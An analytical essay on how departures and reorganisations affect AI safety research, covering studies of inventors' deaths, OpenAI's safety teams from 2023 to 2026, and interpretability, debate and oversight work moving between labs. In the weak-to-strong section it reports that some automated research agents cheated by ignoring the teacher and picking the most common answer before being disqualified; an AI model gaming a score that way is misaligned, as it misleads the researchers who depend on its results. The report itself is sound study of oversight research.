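*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study the past collaborators of 4,714 inventors who died at or before the age of 60. It compared them with the past collaborators of living inventors matched by age and number of patent applications. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

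Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to *team-specific capital*, the extra productivity people gain from having worked together before. They found no comparable loss among colleagues at the same company who had never invented anything with the dead inventor, which is evidence against general disruption as the cause. The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together more closely, and it shrank a great deal when the economists left out patents the two had invented together. Most of the loss was therefore joint work that never happened, although the survivors' other patents suffered too.

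Two researchers may be productive together because they suited each other from the start or because they learned to work together. The evidence favours learning, since the value of a collaboration seems to grow over time. Two people who have worked together for three years would therefore lose more by separating than two who had just met. If one member of a team of five left and the other four each lost 15% of their output, the team would lose the equivalent of 60% of one person's work, in addition to the work of the person who left.

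In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greatest for collaborators working on ideas similar to the star's, and being in the same place as the star mattered less. Researchers at other institutions may therefore lose something when a leading figure leaves a field. But a star's absence can also make room for others. Later work, mentioned in *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), found that newcomers entered a field after a star's death.

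Poege and colleagues examined 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. The surviving collaborators' yearly patents fell by about 2%, roughly a third of the American effect over the same period. Patents fell by about 5% among collaborators at other employers, with no measurable drop among those who had the same employer as the dead inventor. The margin of error for that last group runs from a drop of about 2.5% to a rise of about 3%, so a small drop is possible.

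Both groups had lost a collaborator, so something must have compensated those at the same employer. Poege and colleagues think it was bargaining power. The employer wants the project to continue and would struggle to find an outsider who knows it, so the remaining collaborators can ask for more resources or better conditions. Consistent with this, they were more likely to be promoted within a year, mainly where the dead inventor had held a senior post, and much less likely to leave in the first six months. Departures fell mainly among those best placed to take over the work.

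Poege and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observed the bargaining itself. They considered other explanations, including outside hires, larger budgets and the possibility that the dead inventor had been redundant, and judged that none fitted all the results as well. The finding should also reassure a project only partly, because it concerns the patents of the people who remain, while the dead inventor's own output still falls to zero. Even if Sofia's four colleagues stay as productive as before, the team loses a fifth of its capacity until someone replaces her, and her colleagues' later patents may belong to a different project.

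For a safety team, the result probably depends on how much the lab wants the work. A lab that needs a deception detector before its next release has good reason to promote Mei and give her more computing power. If management already doubted the project, it might use Sofia's departure as a chance to let the project shrink, and her colleagues would gain no leverage.

In the German data, the overall fall in patents became statistically clear only from the third year after a death. A lab that checked on a team six months after a departure might find its output unchanged and wrongly conclude that the person had not been essential.

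### How far this applies to AI safety

Sofia's old team can still call her, which they couldn't do if she had died. Poege and colleagues did not count moves between employers as the same kind of loss as a death, because former collaborators often keep exchanging knowledge. A five-minute call to Sofia would keep Mei from putting the 60 questions back, but Mei would have to know there was something to ask.

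Confidentiality limits such calls, especially when the work is secret. Two theorists of debate can discuss a published proof wherever they work, but Sofia and Mei may not be allowed to discuss an unreleased model once they work for competing labs. DeepMind's noncompete clauses could help for a while, since a researcher waiting one out is presumably still free to answer DeepMind's questions.

Most of what the American co-inventors lost was joint work rather than information, so phone calls would not restore it. Sofia can explain an old experiment in five minutes, but she can't spend every Thursday at the whiteboard with Karl. Unless they move together, a departure to a competitor ends their collaboration almost as completely as a death would. The studies of deaths therefore probably overestimate how much information a team loses when someone changes jobs, but they may be about right for the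 loss of a working partnership.

Resignations also come with notice, unlike unexpected deaths. Even a few weeks gives the team time to write down what Sofia knows or have AI agents search the logs while she is there to correct them.

The speed of AI research also affects how much a team loses. David and Brachet point out that new technology makes existing experience less valuable, so a company loses less when an experienced person leaves. *Learning and Forgetting*, Lanier Benkard's study of aircraft production, found that only some experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. The same is probably true of experience with AI models. Sofia's knowledge of how one model reacts to certain questions may be worthless a year later, but her knowledge of how a test can mislead its designers should stay useful much longer.

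In the forgetting model, a newcomer reaches 65% of a predecessor's level in a year when 77% of knowledge survives each quarter. When 95% survives, the newcomer reaches only 19% in a year and 34% in two. Fast-changing methods make people easier to replace, but they prevent a team from accumulating much knowledge, which removes part of the reason for running a long project. Departures should hurt most in slow-moving work such as agent foundations, where an old theorem, or an old reason for giving up on one, stays useful.

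Turnover can also help a team that has settled on a wrong answer. In 1991 James March published a simulation in which members of an organisation learn from its shared rules, and the organisation revises those rules to match the beliefs of members who understand the world better. When the world keeps changing, replacing some members can increase what the organisation knows. The best rate of replacement depends on how quickly members learn and how quickly the rules change.

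*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) works out a simple case by hand. Suppose the team's guidelines say that a test is sound, and only one member knows that it isn't. At each step, that person adopts the official view with probability p, and the guidelines change to the correct view with probability q. The chance that the whole team ends up with the correct view is q/(p + q - pq). If q is 0.1 and p is 0.9, so that people conform quickly, the chance is 11%. If p is only 0.1, it is 53%. Once everyone holds the wrong belief, a team with no turnover keeps it forever, but a newcomer may arrive with the right one.

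Mei might therefore ask why the team trusts a test that everyone else stopped questioning years ago. But in March's model, someone who leaves takes away only a set of beliefs, and training a newcomer takes no time or effort. The model leaves out the partnership with Karl, the unlogged failures and the year or more that Mei needs to catch up. It supports occasionally bringing in an outsider more than it supports losing Sofia.

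## When a safety team is dissolved or loses its leaders: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

A project can also lose its whole team at once. OpenAI dissolved three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and in July 2026 it divided up the work of a fourth, though it denies disbanding that one. Journalists followed these changes closely, so their coverage is the fullest public record of what happens to safety work when a lab reorganises. Much of that record comes from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI often did not answer reporters' questions.

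### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

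The announcement promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that. One of them said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% of that compute every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year.

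A New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised in 2026, put the team's actual share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Assuming that figure and the promise refer to the same total, the team got 5% to 10% of what it was promised if OpenAI owed it 20% every year, and 20% to 40% if OpenAI owed it 5% every year. Under the back-loaded schedule, the team would have been on track, but OpenAI dissolved it more than two years before the large final share was due.

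In practice the team depended on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. A four-year project would have faced about 16 of those reviews. Researchers could also ask for extra processors between reviews, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published research, though one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

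The sources described Sutskever as the only member with enough standing to win the team more computing power. In November 2023 he voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. After the staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, but he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. A count of departures would therefore date his exit about six months after the team lost his support.

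Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's formal departure. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Superalignment had lasted a little over ten months, or 22% of its planned time.

More safety researchers left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left. At OpenAI's company-wide departure rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but this one lost about 14. Although Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and gave round numbers, Goldman names ten people who left, which would account for most of the drop. Kokotajlo didn't think they had coordinated,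 and described them as "individually giving up".

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared to develop, use and govern increasingly capable AI. This work was ongoing and, unlike Superalignment's, had no deadline. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team at the same time.

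In his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reprinted, Brundage wrote that the economic researchers, who had until recently been part of the team, were moving under OpenAI's new chief economist and that the other members were joining various teams. He was also working with a colleague, Joshua Achiam, to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that Achiam was building.

Fewer people who knew the background to this work remained at OpenAI. The newsletter looked up four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company. At OpenAI's usual departure rate, about 11 would still have been there. Some authors may appear on more than one paper, so the sample could be smaller than 29 people.

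Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, after about 16 months, and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left in July 2026, after nine years at OpenAI.

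Mission Alignment had a different purpose from Superalignment, although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. The projects Mission Alignment is known to have inherited came from Brundage, and they lost this second team within a year and a half. A careful handover can keep a project going through one reorganisation, but only for as long as the receiving team lasts.

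### Preparedness and its heads

The Preparedness team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models could contribute to catastrophes, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to design ways to prevent that. The work has no natural end, because each new model needs its own assessment. Obsolete dates the team's founding to December 2023 and describes its first two changes of leadership, neither of which OpenAI announced publicly. The last entry in the table comes from TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

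| Head of Preparedness | In post | Approximate months | Next role, also at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | December 2023 to July 2024 | 7 | Research on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to late March 2025 | 8 | Intern on a healthcare team |
| No named head | Late March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | 5 | Implications of AI that improves itself |

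The three heads served less than seven months each on average, and none of them left OpenAI on giving up the post.

In the months when Preparedness had no named head, several teams shared its work, and OpenAI put decisions about safety rules under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group's leadership rotates every year, which a spokesperson told Obsolete was meant to balance continuity of knowledge with fresh perspectives. A year is short for a research project, but no head of Preparedness lasted that long. Sandhini Agarwal, who was chairing the group in April 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

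Replacing a team's leader doesn't necessarily interrupt its daily work. After OpenAI moved Mądry, Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team's day-to-day operations, so Candela did not have to rebuild them alone. But the team may have lost influence, since a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

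In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. According to Maxwell Zeff in Wired, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took on a wider role as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 and had led safety systems since 2024, left after the change. Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff. OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and products.

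Critics objected that a safety team inside a research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, notes that Glaese, who is in charge of safety, reports to Chen, the research chief. Chen and the critics may both be right, because safety researchers who work beside a model's developers could find problems sooner but have more trouble stopping a release.

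The next month, according to TNW, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

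Both accounts say that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, but they disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. Earlier in July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had a head of Preparedness, but Scandinaro had moved to a narrower job by the time of the dispute. If OpenAI's account is correct, Jain would have to combine the separate assessments while also running the rest of safety.

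TNW gives a reasonable argument for dividing the work. A central risk team can write warnings that nobody acts on, while analysts who sit with the engineers may get problems fixed. The drawback is that the cyber specialists and the biologists might each find a model's risks tolerable, and nobody would have the job of considering the two risks together.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation after Superalignment

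Superalignment published its first paper in December 2023, about halfway through its short existence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examined how people could supervise an AI system much more capable than themselves. No such system existed, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on questions with correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

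The strong model could have learned to copy the mistakes. But it had already picked up a great deal from its general training, so the labels might only need to show it which task to perform, leaving it to perform the task better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues measured this with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score - teacher's score) / (ceiling - teacher's score)

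The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 75%, with a ceiling of 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

A GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that encouraged the student to be confident even when it disagreed with its teacher, and the figure rose to nearly 80%. The results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which was a serious weakness because companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues also warned that a future system might know human behaviour so well that it would copy human mistakes more easily.

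At least six of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by October 2024: Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever. At the company-wide rate, about two would have left. Another author, Pavel Izmailov, had moved from Superalignment to reasoning within OpenAI, according to a biography on the event page for a February 2024 talk about the paper (OpenAI, 2024), though the same page elsewhere still lists Izmailov as a Superalignment researcher. If the biography is right, the project had already lost a researcher to other work three months before its leaders resigned.

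The research continued anyway. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) had announced the release of the code and a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with publicly available models and found the effect across 21 language datasets. Most of the improvements it tried failed, and only the extra confidence term showed signs of helping consistently.

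Academic researchers also studied why the effect occurs. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on choosing weak supervisors, cites at least four theoretical papers from the two main machine-learning conferences of 2025. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the strong model learns the target task from its teacher and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher never had, but the teacher's errors limit the strong model's accuracy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any built-in advantage, using a simple case in which teacher and student are the same kind of model and the student sees too few of the teacher's labels to copy it exactly.

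Three of the original authors continued related work at Anthropic, which Leike had joined. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns and Leike (2025) looked for ways to draw out a model's abilities without outside supervision. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in a project involving Anthropic, then tested such methods on three difficulties likely to arise in practice. No method handled all three reliably.

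Leike and Kirchner returned to the 2023 problem in April 2026, this time with AI agents doing the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent started from a different idea, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The test was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done badly.

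Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. It gave no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. Some agents also cheated, for example by ignoring the teacher and always choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers caught this and disqualified those entries.

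Superalignment aimed to build an automated alignment researcher by mid-2027. Anthropic's agents, a narrow version of such a researcher, appeared 15 months before that deadline. Anthropic cautions that they are not general-purpose alignment scientists, because it chose a problem with a single score to improve, and most alignment problems have no such score. In a later report, Anthropic extends the approach to public tests for failures such as deception and flattery.

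This line of research was unusually easy for other people to continue. Burns and colleagues pointed out that researchers could run the experiment with any pair of stronger and weaker models. A newcomer needed only the published method, a cheap pair of models and the scoring formula. Ruth's hypothetical project would be much harder to restart elsewhere because it depends on in-house software and people's memory of what failed.

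Outsiders did not carry over every part of OpenAI's setup, though. OpenAI's original models spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute, while the two models in Anthropic's main experiment differed only about eightfold in size. Size and compute are different measures, but the gap between teacher and student was clearly smaller in Anthropic's experiment. Research on that smaller gap may be less informative about supervising a system far beyond human ability.

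### Whether neglect caused the exits

Leike said he resigned because OpenAI had neglected safety. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with management over priorities for some time. He also said that the team had struggled to get computing power in the preceding months. On this account, neglect was already harming the work before it led people to resign.

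Departures also seem to have made the neglect worse. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power grew after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. They could both be right if the team was short of resources from the start and had even fewer without Sutskever's support. Leike's resignation would then have been both a result of the neglect and the occasion for ending the team.

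The order of events was different in other cases. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment about five months before Achiam left the company, and it began merging safety with research before Heidecke's exit became public. Those departures probably didn't cause the reorganisations, unless managers already knew they were coming. Brundage's resignation and the end of AGI Readiness became public together. He wanted more independence and had found OpenAI's limits on publishing too restrictive, a different complaint from a lack of resources.

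Management may also have changed its mind about what safety work it wanted, causing both the cuts and the exits. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories for controlling future ones. Under such a policy, the company might reasonably give a researcher hired to work on superintelligence less computing power, and the researcher might reasonably leave. One of Axios' sources called the executive departures of 2026 an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Management also chooses whom to dismiss, as with the firings that OpenAI defended in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

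OpenAI's budget records could help separate these explanations. If neglect drove people out, the team's allocation should have been low or falling before its members began looking for other jobs. If exits caused the neglect, the allocation should have dropped after November 2023, and by more than it did for comparable research teams. The comparison matters because a general shortage of processors could have led managers to refuse every team's requests. The dates when people decided to leave would be more useful than their last days at work. Kokotajlo, for example, was already considering leaving before the board crisis but didn't quit until April 2024.

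Another test would be to look at safety teams whose leaders left for reasons unrelated to the company's priorities, such as illness or a family move. If those teams usually kept their computing power and projects, departures alone would not explain what happened to Superalignment. The studies of inventors' deaths rely on the same reasoning. One company would have far too few such cases, so the test would need records from several labs.

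The evidence so far is consistent with neglect harming Superalignment first and the loss of Sutskever then making things worse. It comes mainly from Leike and anonymous sources, most of whom agree that there was a shortage but disagree about when it began.

Short stays explain little of this. Sutskever had been at OpenAI since its founding in 2015, Achiam stayed nine years, Brundage six and Heidecke about five, but the teams and posts changed quickly. A project leader at OpenAI in 2023 could have chosen long-serving colleagues and still have lost the project within a year.

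### What stayed in place

After Superalignment ended, OpenAI still employed many of its members, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that some had moved to teams where they could do similar work. The published code and paper were unaffected. But the four-year goal no longer had the team responsible for it or either of that team's leaders. AGI Readiness had a clearer successor, the economic research group, which continued to work on the same subject under a new manager.

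The Preparedness team left written rules, chiefly the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities OpenAI should look for and what it should do when a model has them. OpenAI published a second version in April 2025, a few weeks after Candela had changed jobs. In early August 2026, days after the team's reported break-up, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the level OpenAI calls critical. TNW notes that the framework existed for exactly this kind of decision. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so we can't tell whether the rules worked without the old team or depended on former members who were still there to apply them.

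Written rules can also change after the people who wrote them have moved on. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was broadly pleased with the second version of the framework but pointed out that it had quietly dropped OpenAI's earlier promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering.

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. Along with board members, the committee included Mądry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. Of these five, only Knight and Pachocki still held the same or similar jobs at the company by April 2025. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, and who was working on them.

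## When a research line moves with its researchers to another lab or a new company

The weak-to-strong research continued after Superalignment ended because its method was public and three of its authors took it up again at Anthropic. Other lines of safety research have moved with their researchers more than once. Chris Olah took his interpretability work from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving took his work on debate from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Jan Leike took his work on scalable oversight from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. They stayed a little over three years on average in the six jobs they left, yet all three lines of research are at least eight years old.

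In all three histories, the research also survived the move. Few people would now remember a line of research that died when its leader changed jobs, so these cases show how a move can work but are poor evidence of how often moves fail.

### What a move costs in time

*Portability* (r) is the share of a project's value that a researcher can take to a new employer. A published proof has a portability close to 1 because a theorist can continue working on it anywhere. Ruth's hypothetical project to detect deception is less portable because her old lab keeps the software, the experiment logs and the model she was studying.

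Suppose the project has run for n years when Ruth leaves to found her company. Work stops for d years while she sets up, and then her new funding lets it run g times as fast as before. T years after she left, the project is further along than it would have been at the old lab if

g(T - d) - (1 - r)n > T

which is the same as T > ((1 - r)n + gd)/(g - 1), provided that g is greater than 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Ruth moves to a new company after three years of work on a project. She keeps 70% of the project's value (a portability of 0.7), loses six months to the move, and then works 1.5 times as fast as before. She breaks even 3.3 years after moving. If she worked twice as fast, she would break even after 1.9 years. If she worked 1.5 times as fast but kept 95% of the project's value, she would break even after 1.8 years. If she worked no faster than before, she would never make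 up for the move. The example shows the danger of moving often, because in the first case, if Ruth moved again after two years, she would leave before she had broken even on the first move.

The formula counts only the work that moves. Anything the old lab does with what it kept is an additional benefit to the field, and in the real cases the old labs often kept quite a lot.

### Interpretability from Google Brain to Anthropic

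Olah spent four years at Google Brain developing tools to visualise what happens inside neural networks, then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, according to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He left with some colleagues to help start Anthropic.

The first move, in 2018, seems to have caused little disruption, because Olah mainly studied InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model that anyone could download, and the visualisation software was open source. Researchers at Google and OpenAI published a joint paper, *Activation Atlas*, in March 2019. A year later Olah, Nick Cammarata and four others at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which proposed explaining networks by tracing circuits, small groups of connected neurons that do one identifiable job.

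The second move slowed the research more. At Anthropic the team switched from image models to language models, which have a different design, and had to write new software to look inside them. Its first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came out in December 2021, a year after Olah left OpenAI, and dealt only with toy models of at most two layers. The team presumably spent much of that year on the new subject and on starting a company. Olah would have had to learn about language models at OpenAI too, so not all of that year should be attributed to the move.

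OpenAI kept several of the people who had written *Zoom In*, and at first its output hardly changed. *Multimodal Neurons*, a paper on neurons that respond both to pictures of Spider-Man and to his written name, appeared three months after Olah left. A paper published so soon after a departure mostly reflects earlier work, so output from the second and third years is better evidence of what the old employer kept.

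OpenAI was still doing interpretability by then, but with weaker results. Cammarata had stayed and started a project that used one language model to explain the neurons of another. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a very large sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, scaling up a technique that Anthropic's team and others had published the year before. So OpenAI benefited from research that Olah's group did after leaving. DeepMind benefited more directly, because Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, went on to lead a DeepMind team that released hundreds of sparse autoencoders in 2024 for anyone to use.

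The research line probably benefited from the second move. Anthropic gave it a growing team and frontier models to study, while OpenAI's interpretability work continued on a smaller scale. But OpenAI had just lost Olah, the team's leader, so we can't know from this comparison what he would have achieved by staying.

### An old reading of the evidence, and a new company

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, and in 2026 published an essay disputing one of the research line's founding conclusions, about neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one, in InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones wherever they don't interfere. If that is right, researchers can learn almost nothing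 about one of a neuron's concepts from the others, and they have to separate the concepts before studying the network. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this.

Superposition was introduced on the evidence of a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing information about cars there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. On this account, the cat and car neuron also has an ordinary explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that it responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars.

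To test the idea, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that about 90% of what its neurons respond to falls under one main function per neuron, while 2% to 4% is still unexplained.

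Some researchers remain doubtful. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The essay is labelled a working hypothesis. It relies on judgements about what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against taking any single score too seriously.

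If the essay is right, the researchers who moved took a mistake with them along with their skills, and it lasted seven years. The moves didn't cause the mistake, since Cammarata stayed at OpenAI and believed it too. They also didn't make it harder to correct, because the model and the paper were public all along. But they may have spread it, as people trained in one group took its assumptions to the next. It took one of the two people who had found the circuit to go back to it, which is some evidence that a research line loses something when its original members turn to other subjects, whether or not they change employers.

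OpenAI soon sought help from Goodfire, the company Cammarata had joined. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. The price under discussion was at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that Goodfire reportedly declined because it expected to be more useful on its own.

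The two companies settled on a smaller arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs, help debug them and study alignment. Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and objects that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

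OpenAI once employed Olah and Cammarata, two of the people who started the study of circuits, and by 2026 it was willing to consider a very large payment for similar expertise. The $5 billion figure doesn't measure what OpenAI lost when they left, because most of Goodfire's work never belonged to OpenAI. One of Goodfire's founders, Tom McGrath, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and left Google in March 2024, according to Contrary Research.

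### Debate and scalable oversight cross paths

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the original debate proposal at OpenAI in 2018. Irving left for DeepMind in 2019, but Christiano and Beth Barnes continued the work at OpenAI with experiments in which people debated each other. In 2020, after Irving had left, they reported the problem of obfuscated arguments, the most important finding about debate in the next few years. The experiments ended because the people running them left. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to start a research organisation, and Barnes later founded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2022, researchers at New York University ran new experiments and found that a single round of argument did not help people answer difficult questions about long texts.

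At DeepMind, Irving also worked on language models more generally. The next major debate protocol, which he wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, appeared only in late 2023, about four years after the move. Competing work at his new employer or the difficulty of the mathematics might explain the delay. Lost files can't, because debate theory is highly portable.

Irving's second move, to AISI in 2024, is more encouraging than the first. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras stayed at DeepMind, and the three have kept writing papers together. AISI doesn't compete with DeepMind, which makes this easier, and the theorists work on open mathematics that neither employer has much reason to keep secret. A few months after Irving left, the experimental group that stayed at DeepMind published a study of weaker models judging debates between stronger ones. The main drawback is that AISI trains no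 frontier models of its own, so it depends on companies for some of the experiments that the theory needs.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *recursive reward modelling* in 2018. In this method, people train an AI system to help them judge the work of a more capable one, then use that one to help judge the next. Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021, and by that September his team there had tested a related idea on whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so a person could check each step without reading the book. In 2022 the same group trained models to point out flaws in summaries that people might miss. OpenAI had large language models and researchers already training them with human feedback, which probably made the work much faster than it would have been at DeepMind.

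DeepMind still had the published proposal, and by then Irving worked there. The two labs had in effect exchanged leading researchers on the same problem within about two years, and each had learned something about the other's approach.

In the second move, Leike announced his new job at Anthropic less than two weeks after resigning from OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI kept publishing Superalignment papers for a couple of months, including one on a model that finds bugs in computer code, but these were finished projects. Staying would not have saved the research line in its old form, because it had already lost its team and its promised computing power. The move to Anthropic looks clearly better than continuing under those conditions.

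| Research line | Moves | From the latest move to the first related major paper | What earlier employers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (Olah) | Google Brain to OpenAI, 2018; to Anthropic, 2020–21 | About 12 months | Open software; several co-authors at OpenAI |
| Debate (Irving) | OpenAI to DeepMind, 2019; to AISI, 2024 | About a year | Two researchers at OpenAI until around 2021; two co-authors and an experimental group at DeepMind |
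| Scalable oversight (Leike) | DeepMind to OpenAI, 2021; to Anthropic, 2024 | About 13 months | A published proposal at DeepMind; finished papers and some former team members at OpenAI |

Even a researcher who hasn't moved can easily take a year to produce a substantial paper, so the real delay was probably shorter than these gaps. All three lines were also easy to move, because they rested on published ideas and each leader was well known enough to negotiate for people and computing power at the new employer. A less famous researcher with an unpublished project would have a lower r and a longer d.

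### Founding a company to gain time

A researcher who doubts that any employer will support a project for long enough can start a company to pursue it. The founder then decides what the company works on. But the company needs funding from investors, and its staff can still leave.

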